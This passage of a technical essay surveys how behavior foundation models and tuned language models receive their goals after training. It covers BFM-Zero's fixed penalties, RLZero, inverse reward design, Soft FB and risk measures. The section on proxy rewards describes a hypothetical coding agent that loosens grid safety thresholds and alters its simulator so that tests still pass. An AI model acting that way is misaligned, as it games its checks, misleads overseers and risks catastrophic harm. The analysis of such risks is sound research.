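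When the first vector z doesn't work well enough, the user can search for a better one. Li and colleagues strapped a 4-kilogram weight to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original vector, it lost its balance within five seconds. They tried many nearby vectors in simulation, kept the best ones, and used them to generate the next set. The vector they found kept the real robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. In a second test, they searched over a sequence of vectors for a leap on a surface with different friction, and reduced the tracking error by about 29%. The network stayed the same in both tests, but each search needed a simulator and a new score to optimise.

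### Objectives that stayed fixed

BFM-Zero's policy doesn't maximise the user's reward alone. In training, it chooses actions to maximise

F(s, a, z)ᵀz + 0.05 × Q_style(s, a, z) + 0.02 × Q_penalty(s, a, z)

Q_style comes from a discriminator, as in Meta Motivo. Q_penalty is the expected discounted sum of six penalties that the designers wrote by hand:

| Penalised behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|
| Joint too close to its limit | −10 |
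| Rolling an ankle | −4 |
| Feet slipping | −2 |
| Parts of the body touching each other | −1 |
| Badly oriented feet | −0.4 |
| Abrupt changes in the commands to the joints | −0.1 |

The designers added these terms because the simulator doesn't model the motors well near their limits, and reaching a limit can damage the hardware. Without the penalties, the real robot became very unstable because it used large control inputs and placed its feet less precisely. In simulation, scores were about the same without the penalties, and sometimes slightly better, so simulated scores alone would not have shown that the penalties were needed.

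The style term steers exploration towards human-like behaviour, and Li and colleagues also credit it for the robot's gentle recovery from falls. They acknowledge that the range and quality of the robot's behaviour depend on the recordings used in training. Meta Motivo is similarly limited and performs poorly on tasks far from its motion capture data, such as movements on the ground.

Li and colleagues describe the pretraining as learning from "reward-free interactions". It is true that nobody chose a task such as walking or sitting in advance. But the agent did receive rewards during training, and they still shape its response to every later task. Q-functions for separate rewards add up, so even with perfect networks, the policy would be optimal for

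user's reward + 0.05 × style reward + 0.02 × penalties

FB's optimality theorem therefore no longer guarantees the best policy for the user's reward by itself.

The user can't easily change this balance. Suppose a longer stride would raise Fᵀz by 3 but lower Q_penalty by 200. The total changes by 3 − 0.02 × 200 = −1, so training favors the shorter stride. If the user multiplied the reward by 10, the gain would be 30 and training should favor the longer stride. But FB-CPR trains the policy on task vectors of one fixed length, and scaling the new z back to that length cancels the multiplication. The reward's scale matters here because the other terms in the total are fixed. Tirinzoni and colleagues call the rescaling safe because multiplying a reward doesn't change which policy is best, but that holds only when the user's reward is the whole objective.

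This arrangement protects users who forget to mention joint limits, and a robot's manufacturer might reasonably want to set such penalties itself. A large enough gain on the task can still outweigh a penalty. A user who wants more caution can add a penalty on joint angles to the reward, since B receives them. B doesn't receive actions, so a penalty on abrupt commands has to be part of training.

The discount factor is fixed too, at 0.98 per step. With 50 steps per second, a reward one second away counts for about 36% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for less than 1%. BFM-Zero is therefore suited to controlling the body from moment to moment. For a long errand, a person or another system would have to supply a series of shorter tasks.

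### Later humanoid models

*Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) also uses the G1, but its pretraining objective is to track reference motions, so it does not leave the reward open. Two systems from October 2026 continue the FB approach, and both keep a style term and a separate term for physically sound movement.

*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a depth camera so that the robot can adapt to stairs, slopes and obstacles. B receives no information about the terrain, so a reward for walking forward gives the same z on any terrain, and the policy uses the camera to decide where to step. But the FB objective controlled the robot's overall path too weakly, so the robot drifted off course or stepped on the spot in front of obstacles.

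Wang and colleagues addressed this by specifying more during training. They gave the policy separate inputs for heading and speed, and added two hand-written rewards for following them. On motions the model had not trained on, removing the heading input raised the average heading error from 6.7 to 14.6 degrees, and removing the speed input raised the velocity error from 0.21 to 0.32 metres per second. The user can still choose the heading and speed after training, but the importance of following them is fixed during training.

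BFM-Zero can't be given a reward for moving a box, because its states include no information about a box. *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the box's position, movement and contact with the robot's hands to the state. In simulation, the model carried a box to its target in 94.3% of trials, pushed it there in 75.0% and kicked it there in 70.0%. When the experimenters knocked the robot over halfway through, it still completed 89.3% of the carrying trials. The success rate of the best competing system, which relies on planned reference motions, dropped from 92.7% to 1.3%. The I-BFM model also carried, pushed and kicked a light box on a real G1.

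The user has to do more work than one might expect from these success rates. Han and colleagues split each task into phases and wrote a reward for each one. For carrying, the rewards cover approaching the box, lifting it, moving it, lowering it and letting go. The system then switches between the resulting task vectors according to distance, contact and progress. Changing a phase's reward requires no retraining, but the user still has to define the phases, write a reward for each and decide when each should end.

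## Giving a trained agent its task in words: RLZero

Even when the reward is left until after training, someone still has to specify it. To have a robot carry a box, for example, Han and colleagues wrote a separate reward for each phase of the task. With RLZero, the user instead types a sentence such as "do lunges".

### Ways to describe a task

FB agents accept several kinds of task description, and each asks something different of the user.

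| Task description | What the user provides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | code that scores any state | easy to get wrong, even for experts |
| Scored examples | scores for perhaps 10,000 states | slow to do by hand |
| Goal | one state | leaves out what happens on the way |
| Demonstration | a recorded motion | someone has to perform it or find it |

A computer can use a formula to score 10,000 states almost instantly, but a person who spent five seconds on each would need about 14 hours. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) describes a way to reduce the number of scores needed. The agent starts with a guess at the task vector and revises it using the reward it receives for each step. It chooses behaviour that should reveal more about the reward without doing too badly in the meantime. But it has to act before it knows its task, and someone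 or something still has to score each step.

Even when a reward is correct, converting it into a task vector can introduce errors. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, the usual least-squares fit can rank good states below bad ones. Suppose the only feature equals 1 in 98 states with a reward of 1 each, and −1 in a single state with a reward of 10. The best-fitting weight is (98 − 10)/99 = 0.89, so the fitted reward is −0.89 in the best state and 0.89 in all the others. The paper proposes accepting a slightly worse fit to keep a wider gap between high-reward and low-reward states.

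### From a sentence to a policy

Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, turn a sentence into a task vector in three steps, which they call "imagine", "project" and "imitate".

In the "imagine" step, a video model generates 32 frames of the robot doing what the sentence describes. Training this model requires no labeled videos of the robot, because an existing encoder already converts videos and sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the sentence describes the video. The video model learns to rebuild clips of the agent's own exploration from their lists, and after training it generates frames from the list for a sentence.

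The generated frames may be physically impossible. They also contain only pixels, while the FB agent needs joint positions and speeds. So in the "project" step, a program searches the agent's past experience for the images most similar to each frame and takes the states recorded with them. It compares short runs of frames because a single image doesn't show how fast a leg is moving.

In the "imitate" step, the task vector is the average of B(s) over the matched states, as when Meta Motivo copies a motion clip. FB would compute the same vector for the reward

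r(s) = ρ_E(s) / ρ(s)

where ρ_E(s) is the share of matched frames in state s and ρ(s) is the share of the training data in that state. States that are common in the video but rare in the data get the highest rewards.

Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation avoids reward hacking because only one pattern of visits matches the video. This is true of the objective they start from, which is to minimise

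D(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = D(ρ_π ‖ ρ) − average of log(ρ_E/ρ) over the states that the policy visits

where ρ_π is the policy's own distribution of states. But they then drop D(ρ_π ‖ ρ), on the grounds that the agent can only use behaviour supported by its data anyway, and replace the logarithm with the plain ratio.

This leaves an ordinary reward, which an agent can hack. Suppose states A and B each make up half the video, but A makes up 10% of the data and B 40%. The rewards are then 5 for A and 1.25 for B. An agent that imitates the video faithfully earns 3.125 per step on average, while one that stays in A earns 5.

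The average also ignores the order of the frames, so "stand up, then sit down" and "sit down, then stand up" could produce nearly the same task vector. When BFM-Zero tracks a motion, it avoids this by recalculating the vector as the motion proceeds.

### Tests with 25 instructions

Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 instructions for four simulated bodies: Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and Stickman, a two-dimensional humanoid. The instructions included "cartwheel", "walk using three legs" and "strut like a horse". The agents learned from exploration data collected without a task. For Stickman, the data also included about 2 million steps from agents trained on rewards for tasks such as running.

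Most of the comparison methods turn the sentence into a reward and train a new agent on it. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to teach a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, with one sentence for each task. A model trained on images and text scores how well the way the agent currently looks matches the sentence, and that score is the reward. Another method, GenRL, generates a video as RLZero does, but then trains a policy to reproduce it.

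There was no true reward to measure success by, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judged the results. It compared a video from each method with one from a baseline agent, trained with the TD3 algorithm on an image-based reward, and chose the video that better matched the instruction. With five runs per instruction, each method had 125 comparisons.

| Method | Wins against the baseline | Win rate |
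|---|---|---|
| Image-based reward, IQL algorithm | 64 | 51.2% |
| Video-based reward, TD3 | 50 | 40.0% |
| Video-based reward, IQL | 56 | 44.8% |
| GenRL | 96 | 76.8% |
| RLZero | 104 | 83.2% |

RLZero won only eight more comparisons than GenRL, which could easily be chance, but it was clearly faster. It took about 25 seconds to produce a policy, most of it spent searching for matching images, while GenRL took three to five hours of training per instruction.

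A win means only that the robot's movement looked more like the instruction than a weak baseline's did, so the results don't show how often it performed a proper cartwheel. No people rated the videos. Sikchi and colleagues also chose instructions that their small video model could plausibly handle. RLZero also came first on a second measure, but that measure is the total of the same ratio reward that RLZero's task vector represents, so I would give it little weight.

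A user who already has a video can skip the "imagine" step. Sikchi and colleagues used 17 clips, some from YouTube and some generated by AI, including one of a cat doing a handstand. With GPT-4o as the judge, RLZero beat SMODICE, which trains a new policy for each clip, in 80% of comparisons for Stickman and 100% for a three-dimensional humanoid controlled by Meta Motivo.

### Misread instructions

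Errors in interpreting the instruction can occur at each step. The video model failed on "kick" for Walker, "bunny hop" for Quadruped and "raise hand while standing in place" for Stickman, and its output was sensitive to the exact wording. Sikchi and colleagues expect larger video models to do better.

The image search sometimes matched the background instead of the robot. It also confused body parts that look alike, such as Walker's head and legs. And it always returns the nearest image, even if the agent has never done anything like the behaviour in the video. The policy can then accurately imitate the wrong states.

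This design lets the user watch the generated video and look at the matched states before the robot moves. Sikchi and colleagues also tried a network that converts the sentence directly into a task vector. With that network, the user can't make this check, and the win rate on Walker was 66%, compared with 91% for the full system.

### Quick corrections and unseen mistakes

The best argument for specifying the task after training is that mistakes become quick to correct. The researchers in Knox and colleagues' survey had to retrain an agent whenever they changed a reward. An RLZero user could try 144 instructions in an hour, at 25 seconds each.

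But an agent optimises a badly stated reward as readily as a good one, and people may not see the result until it matters. The driving researchers watched how their agents drove under each reward, but someone who gives a pretrained robot a new task may first see the behaviour on the robot itself. Testing it in simulation first requires a simulator that includes whatever might go wrong.

Zero-shot methods also assume that the user knows the reward exactly. If the user doesn't, Ollivier points out, the uncertainty does not make the policy more cautious. Suppose a robot can finish in a cell that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, or in a cell certain to be worth 1. The risky cell is worth 2 on average, so the policy with the best average result goes straight there. It can't change course if the first rewards it receives are bad.

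Ollivier suggests that meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to adapt to new tasks, is probably better when the reward is uncertain. Another option is to subtract a penalty for variance. In this example the variance of the risky cell is 96, so a penalty of 0.05 times the variance lowers its value from 2 to −2.8, and the robot chooses the safe cell.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

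An agent can also treat the stated reward as a clue to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × V)

Here V is the true reward an agent would earn in that environment by following the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at stating rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

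In one example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, because the environment she has in mind contains none. An agent that follows her reward there never touches lava, so V is the same whether lava's true value is −10, 0 or 10. If these three values were equally likely before Alice stated her reward, they remain equally likely afterwards.

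The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that plans with the average will cross it to avoid a detour with a penalty of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst case, −10, and takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world in which lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. Their robot entered lava much less often than one that took the stated reward literally. It did so even when it had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw readings for each cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot could mistake lava for a target. Their robot had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on the labels instead of the raw readings, which was harder.

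In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but on the test maps one classified lava as a target and the other classified it as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected. Similarly, points did not reliably track progress in CoastRunners.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains that a robot can assume the worst of the possible rewards for each state separately or for a whole route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the state-by-state version more reliable. Their program considers only a sample of possible rewards, and the whole-route version needs a single reward in that sample to be bad for every unfamiliar kind of terrain.

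The main drawback is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer questions. The true reward must also be among the possibilities the robot considers, though *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that these can differ from the rewards the designer can state. The experiments used artificial rewards instead of ones written by people, and people's mistakes may follow other patterns.

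A pretrained agent could make this method faster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to solve a planning problem for each reward, which limited them to simple environments. FB can quickly produce a policy for each possible reward and estimate how well that policy would do under the other rewards. But an agent pretrained on data without lava would have the same problem as the car whose data contained no crashes. All three rewards for lava would give the same task vector, so the agent would have no reason to take the detour.

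### Proxy rewards and very capable agents

Misread instructions do little harm when the agent is a simulated Walker. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a very capable agent that maximises a proxy reward based only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent manages the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

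Their theory uses two reference points. The first is the value of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. An untrained humanoid, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value V̄ of letting a very capable agent maximise an arbitrary reward. They expect this to be much worse, because the agent could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† between the two.

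To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the arbitrary one. D compares two coins whose chances of landing heads are V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. A capable agent that tries to bring about a given outcome has some probability of succeeding, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest such probability across all outcomes. Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome, plus enough alternatives that the agent can reach at least one of them.

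This number depends heavily on the assumptions. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the total is about half a gigabyte, which is not obviously infeasible. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. I would question this assumption first, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to nearly all of them. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes share a reward. They argue that the number of alternatives would still be huge if similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

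They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it weakly enough, for instance because the agent has to stay close to a harmless starting policy. BFM-Zero's preference for human-like movement may have a similar effect, although its designers added it for other reasons.

The theorem applies only partly to agents that get their reward after training, because it assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment. A user who waits can watch the agent first and use what they see to write a better reward, but waiting gains them nothing if they ignore what the agent has learned. Marklund and colleagues expect feedback and questions during the agent's work to help too, but they have not proved how much. Replacing a bad reward afterwards helps only if the damage is reversible, as it is when Walker makes the wrong movement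 for "kick" but may not be when an agent runs a power grid.

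## Choosing the optimisation criterion after training: Soft FB

FB converts the user's formula, video or sentence into a reward, then looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of that reward. Some aims can't be expressed as maximising such a sum. Soft FB, a variant of FB from February 2026, lets the user replace the sum with another objective after training.

### What a sum of rewards can't express

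Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that the hypothesis fails for some tasks if the reward can depend only on the latest step.

Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and presses one button per visit. Its owner wants it to press red in one room and blue in the other, but doesn't mind which way round. The state is the room the robot is in. Call the rewards for red and blue a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second. Leaving out discounting, a round trip earns:

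| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | a + d |
| blue | red | yes | b + c |
| red | red | no | a + c |
| blue | blue | no | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Discounting only multiplies c and d by γ, so the two sums stay equal. If the state also recorded the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for changing colour would solve the problem, so the failure depends on what the designer puts in the state.

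Abel and colleagues also show that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward, even when the designer can choose γ. They drew random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and found such tasks in almost every setting they tried. The share of inexpressible tasks grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

These are counterexamples rather than exact conditions, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, supply the conditions. They start from a person's preferences between gambles over histories, which are records of everything that happened in a run. A reward can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

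- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers "A or C" to "B or C" at the same odds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by γ(t), a number between 0 and 1.

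The value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The button task violates the last axiom. Blue is the better choice in the second room if the agent pressed red in the first, and the worse choice if it pressed blue. Multiplying the difference between two choices by a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink it but can't change which choice is better.

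Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while using at most one battery per day on average. Plan A makes one delivery a day with one battery, and plan B makes two with two batteries, so only A is allowed. If the robot instead tosses a coin each day to decide whether to follow its plan or stay at home, B averages one delivery and one battery a day, which is allowed, and beats A's average of half a delivery.

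In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, preferences that satisfy the axioms determine the discount factor γ(t) as well as the reward. They therefore fix how much later rewards count, even if the person who holds them has never thought about discounting.

### Objectives based on visit counts

A general utility replaces the sum of rewards with f(M), where f is any differentiable function. M lists the share of discounted time a policy spends on each state-action pair, so its entries add up to 1.

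The simplest environment in which this matters is a machine with two levers and only one state. If the user wants the agent to try everything equally often, f can be the entropy of M:

H(M) = −(sum of M × ln M over all states and actions)

Pulling each lever half the time scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and always pulling the same lever scores 0. No reward function makes the even split the only optimal policy. If both levers give the same reward, all policies are equally good, and otherwise the best policy always pulls the lever with the higher reward.

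To copy a demonstration, the user can set f to −D(M ‖ M_E), where M_E holds the demonstrator's shares. This fixes the flaw in RLZero's simplified reward, which scored staying in state A higher than dividing time between A and B. With this f, dividing time evenly scores 0 and staying in A scores −0.69.

Soft FB can only partly handle the goal of avoiding rare disasters. A user can limit the average share of time in lava, although a hard limit has to be replaced with a steep penalty so that f is differentiable. The villages' rule of judging by the worse-off village also works if they apply it to expected returns. But M contains only averages over runs, so a user can't use it to limit the variance of the return, the chance that the return falls below some level, or how bad the worst runs are.

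For example, suppose one lever pays 1 and the other pays 0, with γ = 0.9. One agent tosses a coin at the start and pulls the same lever for ever. Another tosses a coin before every pull. Both have an M of one half for each lever, so no function of M can distinguish them, and both have an expected return of 5. But the first agent's return is either 10 or 0, while the second's has a standard deviation of only about 1.1.

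Even exploration has the same weakness, because the first agent gets a perfect entropy score without ever trying both levers in one run. According to Bagatella and colleagues, earlier methods for general utilities typically return such mixtures of policies. Soft FB instead returns a single policy that can randomise at every step.

### An entropy bonus during training

Ordinary FB may have no policy that mixes the levers. Suppose B is (1, 0) for one lever and (0, 1) for the other, so that z is the pair of rewards. The policy for z pulls the lever with the higher reward, or a fixed one if they tie. These policies meet every condition of FB's optimality theorem, because an ordinary reward always has a best policy that never randomises. But since none of them randomises, they all get the lowest possible entropy score.

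Soft FB therefore trains its policies to maximise

expected value of the sum of γᵗ × (reward + entropy of the policy's choice at step t)

In the lever example, the best policy now pulls each lever with probability proportional to exp(reward). Equal rewards give an even split, while rewards of 0 and −2.2 give probabilities of about 90% and 10%.

The same trick works in any finite environment. If a policy π gives every action nonzero probability and the reward is ln π(a | s), then the objective with the entropy bonus for another policy π′ is minus the expected discounted sum of D(π′ ‖ π). This is at most 0, and equals 0 when π′ = π. Every such policy π is therefore optimal for some reward with an entropy bonus, so an exact Soft FB has a task vector for it.

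From this, Bagatella and colleagues prove that for any differentiable f and any ε > 0, some task vector gives a policy within ε of the best possible utility. The proof takes the best policy and replaces a fraction α of its choices with random actions. Soft FB can represent the result, and its M differs from that of the best policy by at most

2α/(1 − γ)

when one adds up the differences over all states and actions. Since f is continuous, a small enough α brings the utility as close to the optimum as one likes.

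The theorem proves that a good task vector exists but doesn't show how to find it, and like FB's optimality theorem, it assumes exact representations. For an ordinary reward, the user can still compute z as an average of r(s)B(s), but a general f usually has no such formula. Bagatella and colleagues instead draw 1,024 random vectors, estimate M for each vector's policy, and keep the vector with the highest f. The search for task vectors in BFM-Zero was similar but needed a simulator, whereas this one uses estimates learned from the original data. Task vectors in practice have 50 dimensions, so 1,024 random samples cover very little of the space.

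The length of z sets how much the policy randomises. At length 0, the policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and as the length approaches 1, the entropy bonus disappears.

### How well the search works

Bagatella and colleagues first used an environment in which the agent picks a point on a plane and stays there. They estimated M either by reweighting the training data with FᵀB or by training a separate generative model of future states. Each score is an average over three training runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

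| Objective | FB | Soft FB | FB, generative model | Soft FB, generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitate a fixed choice | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Imitate a random choice | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Explore evenly | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Stay near a goal, but under 90% of the time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
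| Divide time between a goal and elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Adding random policies alone raises the average by 0.09, and improving the estimates of M alone raises it by 0.14. Doing both raises it by 0.35, because a larger choice of policies helps only if the search can identify the good ones. The rank correlation between Soft FB's estimated and true scores averaged 0.48 without the generative model and was 0.99 with it. The result for staying under 90% is uncertain, with a margin of error of 0.52.

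The larger test used Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped and Maze. The entropy columns compare FB with Soft FB, both with generative models. The last column shows Soft FB's average return on ordinary reward tasks with task vectors of length 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Environment | Entropy of states | Entropy of states and actions | Return at length 0 / 0.5 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 12.6 → 14.0 | 9.9 → 18.0 | 123 / 688 / 702 |
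| Cheetah | 11.7 → 13.6 | 11.7 → 17.8 | 77 / 399 / 446 |
| Quadruped | 13.4 → 14.4 | 10.1 → 19.1 | 171 / 696 / 668 |
| Maze | 10.8 → 11.2 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 0 / 350 / 522 |

Soft FB's advantage is large when the score rewards varied actions, which an agent can achieve by adding randomness to its movements, and much smaller when only the states count. In every environment except Cheetah, the margin of error for Soft FB's state entropy overlapped with that of a randomly chosen FB policy. The generative-model version of Soft FB also had no clear advantage over the generative-model version of FB on two other objectives, which limited or balanced the robots' speeds in different directions. Bagatella and colleagues note that policies without randomness may be enough for these two objectives.

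The extra flexibility seems to do little harm on ordinary rewards. With almost no entropy bonus, Soft FB matched FB's returns, and on Quadruped it exceeded them. But leaving more randomness in the policy can greatly reduce the return. In Maze, halving the length of the vector cut the return by a third.

### Choosing the attitude to risk

An agent's attitude to risk can be chosen after training only if the agent has learned how its state visits vary from run to run. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that learns a probability distribution over whole records of discounted visits. For example, suppose a policy walks to a fork, then turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 or goes left with probability 1/3. The method keeps a separate record for each of these three outcomes, along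 with its probability, whereas the ordinary successor measure averages them into one record.

A reward chosen after training gives each record a return. Suppose going right is worth 10, going left −6 and turning back 0. The expected return is 3. A cautious user might instead use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the worst outcomes. At a level of 0.4, the worst 40% of runs include all the left turns, which make up a third of runs, and some of the runs that turn back, so the CVaR is −6 × (1/3)/0.4 = −5. Raising the level to 1 gives the expected value, and lowering it towards 0 gives the worst case, so the user can set their attitude to risk with one number.

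Wiltzer and colleagues tested this on a grid where random wind pushes the agent into corners. They trained models of two policies without using rewards, then supplied two new reward functions. Under one of these, the first policy had the higher mean return and the second had the higher 0.4-CVaR. The models ranked the policies correctly by both measures. They also predicted returns more accurately than a learned next-step model, whose errors built up over each simulated run.

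However, this ranks existing policies and doesn't create new ones. If every policy in the collection is reckless, the user can choose only the least reckless. The reward also has to be a deterministic function of the state.

The earlier *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (2021) does choose actions according to risk. It learns a separate distribution for each feature's total, which leaves out how the totals vary together. If both levers give a reward of 1, the agent that tosses one coin always gets 10, but the separate distributions show only that each lever contributes either 0 or 10. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) learns joint distributions of several returns, which would preserve this information.

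Finding the best policy for a risk criterion is harder still, because the best action can depend on past rewards, as it did for the villages. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1, which is better if the penalty per unit of variance is above 2. A policy that doesn't take the first reward into account can't do this. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) avoids the problem by applying CVaR at every step instead of once to the total return. This guarantees that some best policy depends only on the current state, but it is a different criterion, so the user may not get the attitude to risk they had in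 mind.

### Choosing the discount factor

An agent can also learn values for several discount factors at once, for example with one set of successor features for γ = 0.9 and another for γ = 0.99. The user can then compare the same policies at either setting. For a fixed policy, the user can even average the two values, which amounts to weighting a reward t steps away by

d(t) = ½ × (0.9ᵗ + 0.99ᵗ)

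Mixing more discount factors gives other discount curves. But the values of existing policies aren't enough to find the best policy for a new curve, and a mixed curve can make the agent reverse its preference as time passes. Suppose a prize of 5 is ten steps away and a prize of 10 is 30 steps away. Under d(t), they are worth 3.13 and 3.91, so the agent should wait for the larger one. Ten steps later, they are worth 5 and 4.70, so it takes the smaller one. With a single γ, the ratio between the two values never changes, so the agent's preference stays the same.

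Planning avoids some of the extra training, because a model of the next step contains no discount factor. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) lets users give a planning agent any discount function. With suitable search settings, the agent's behaviour matched the theory for exponential, hyperbolic and power-law discounting. FB would need a separate F for each discount factor, or one F that takes γ as an input, and training would have to cover the policies for all the discount factors.

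Most zero-shot research, including Zheng and colleagues' paper on BREEZE, treats γ as part of the environment rather than the user's choice. Designers may have set γ lower than the task calls for. According to *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this can help an agent generalise, depending on how much data it has and how evenly the data cover the states. Standard tests may not reveal a poor choice of γ, because they usually don't measure discounted returns. *ABI* (2026), whose theory concerns discounted returns, notes that zero-shot benchmarks report undiscounted returns or whether the agent reached its goal.

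Soft FB lets the user choose f, and Wiltzer and colleagues' method lets the user choose the reward and the attitude to risk. Both fix the states, the actions and the data during training, and both build γ into the visit records. At γ = 0.98, which Bagatella and colleagues used for their robots, everything from step 200 onwards makes up 1.8% of M. If a room is 200 steps from the start, no policy can spend more than 1.8% of its discounted time there, so the objective "explore the building evenly" can't express what the user intends. The user could give the distant room more weight in f, but that would also magnify any error in its estimated visits.

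## Language models: choosing between rewards when the text is generated

Developers of language models also have to balance several objectives. A thorough answer to a dangerous question is helpful but not harmless, and users disagree about which matters more. Developers can tune a separate model for every balance of objectives, or they can tune one model per reward and let the user set the weight of each reward when the text is generated.

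### Tuning with a penalty

When developers tune a language model by reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward arrives when the answer is complete. It usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements to score answers.

The reward model is only a proxy, so developers also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the version they started from. For a given prompt, the tuned model π maximises

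expected value of r(y) − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a whole answer, r(y) is its reward, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

To see why, call this distribution π\*. The quantity to maximise equals −β × D(π ‖ π\*) plus a constant, so it is largest when π equals π\*. If β is 1 and two answers are equally likely under the reference model, an answer whose reward is 1.39 higher is about four times as likely as the other under π\*.

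### Multiplying the tuned models

Suppose developers have tuned one model on reward r₁ and another on r₂, with the same reference model and the same β. A user then asks for the reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, where the weights add up to 1. Raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂, which is proportional to π_ref(y)^(w₁ + w₂) × exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y))/β)

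Since w₁ + w₂ = 1, the right-hand side is the best model for the weighted reward. Nobody has to train that model or even have access to the two rewards.

For example, suppose there are two possible answers. The first model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) = 0.490 and √(0.2 × 0.7) = 0.374. Dividing both by their sum gives about 0.57 and 0.43.

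The formula is exact for whole answers, but its last step requires a sum over every possible answer, and there are far too many to add up. In practice, a program multiplies the models' probabilities for each possible next token, picks a token, and repeats. This is an approximation because it ignores how closely the models' predictions for later tokens will agree.

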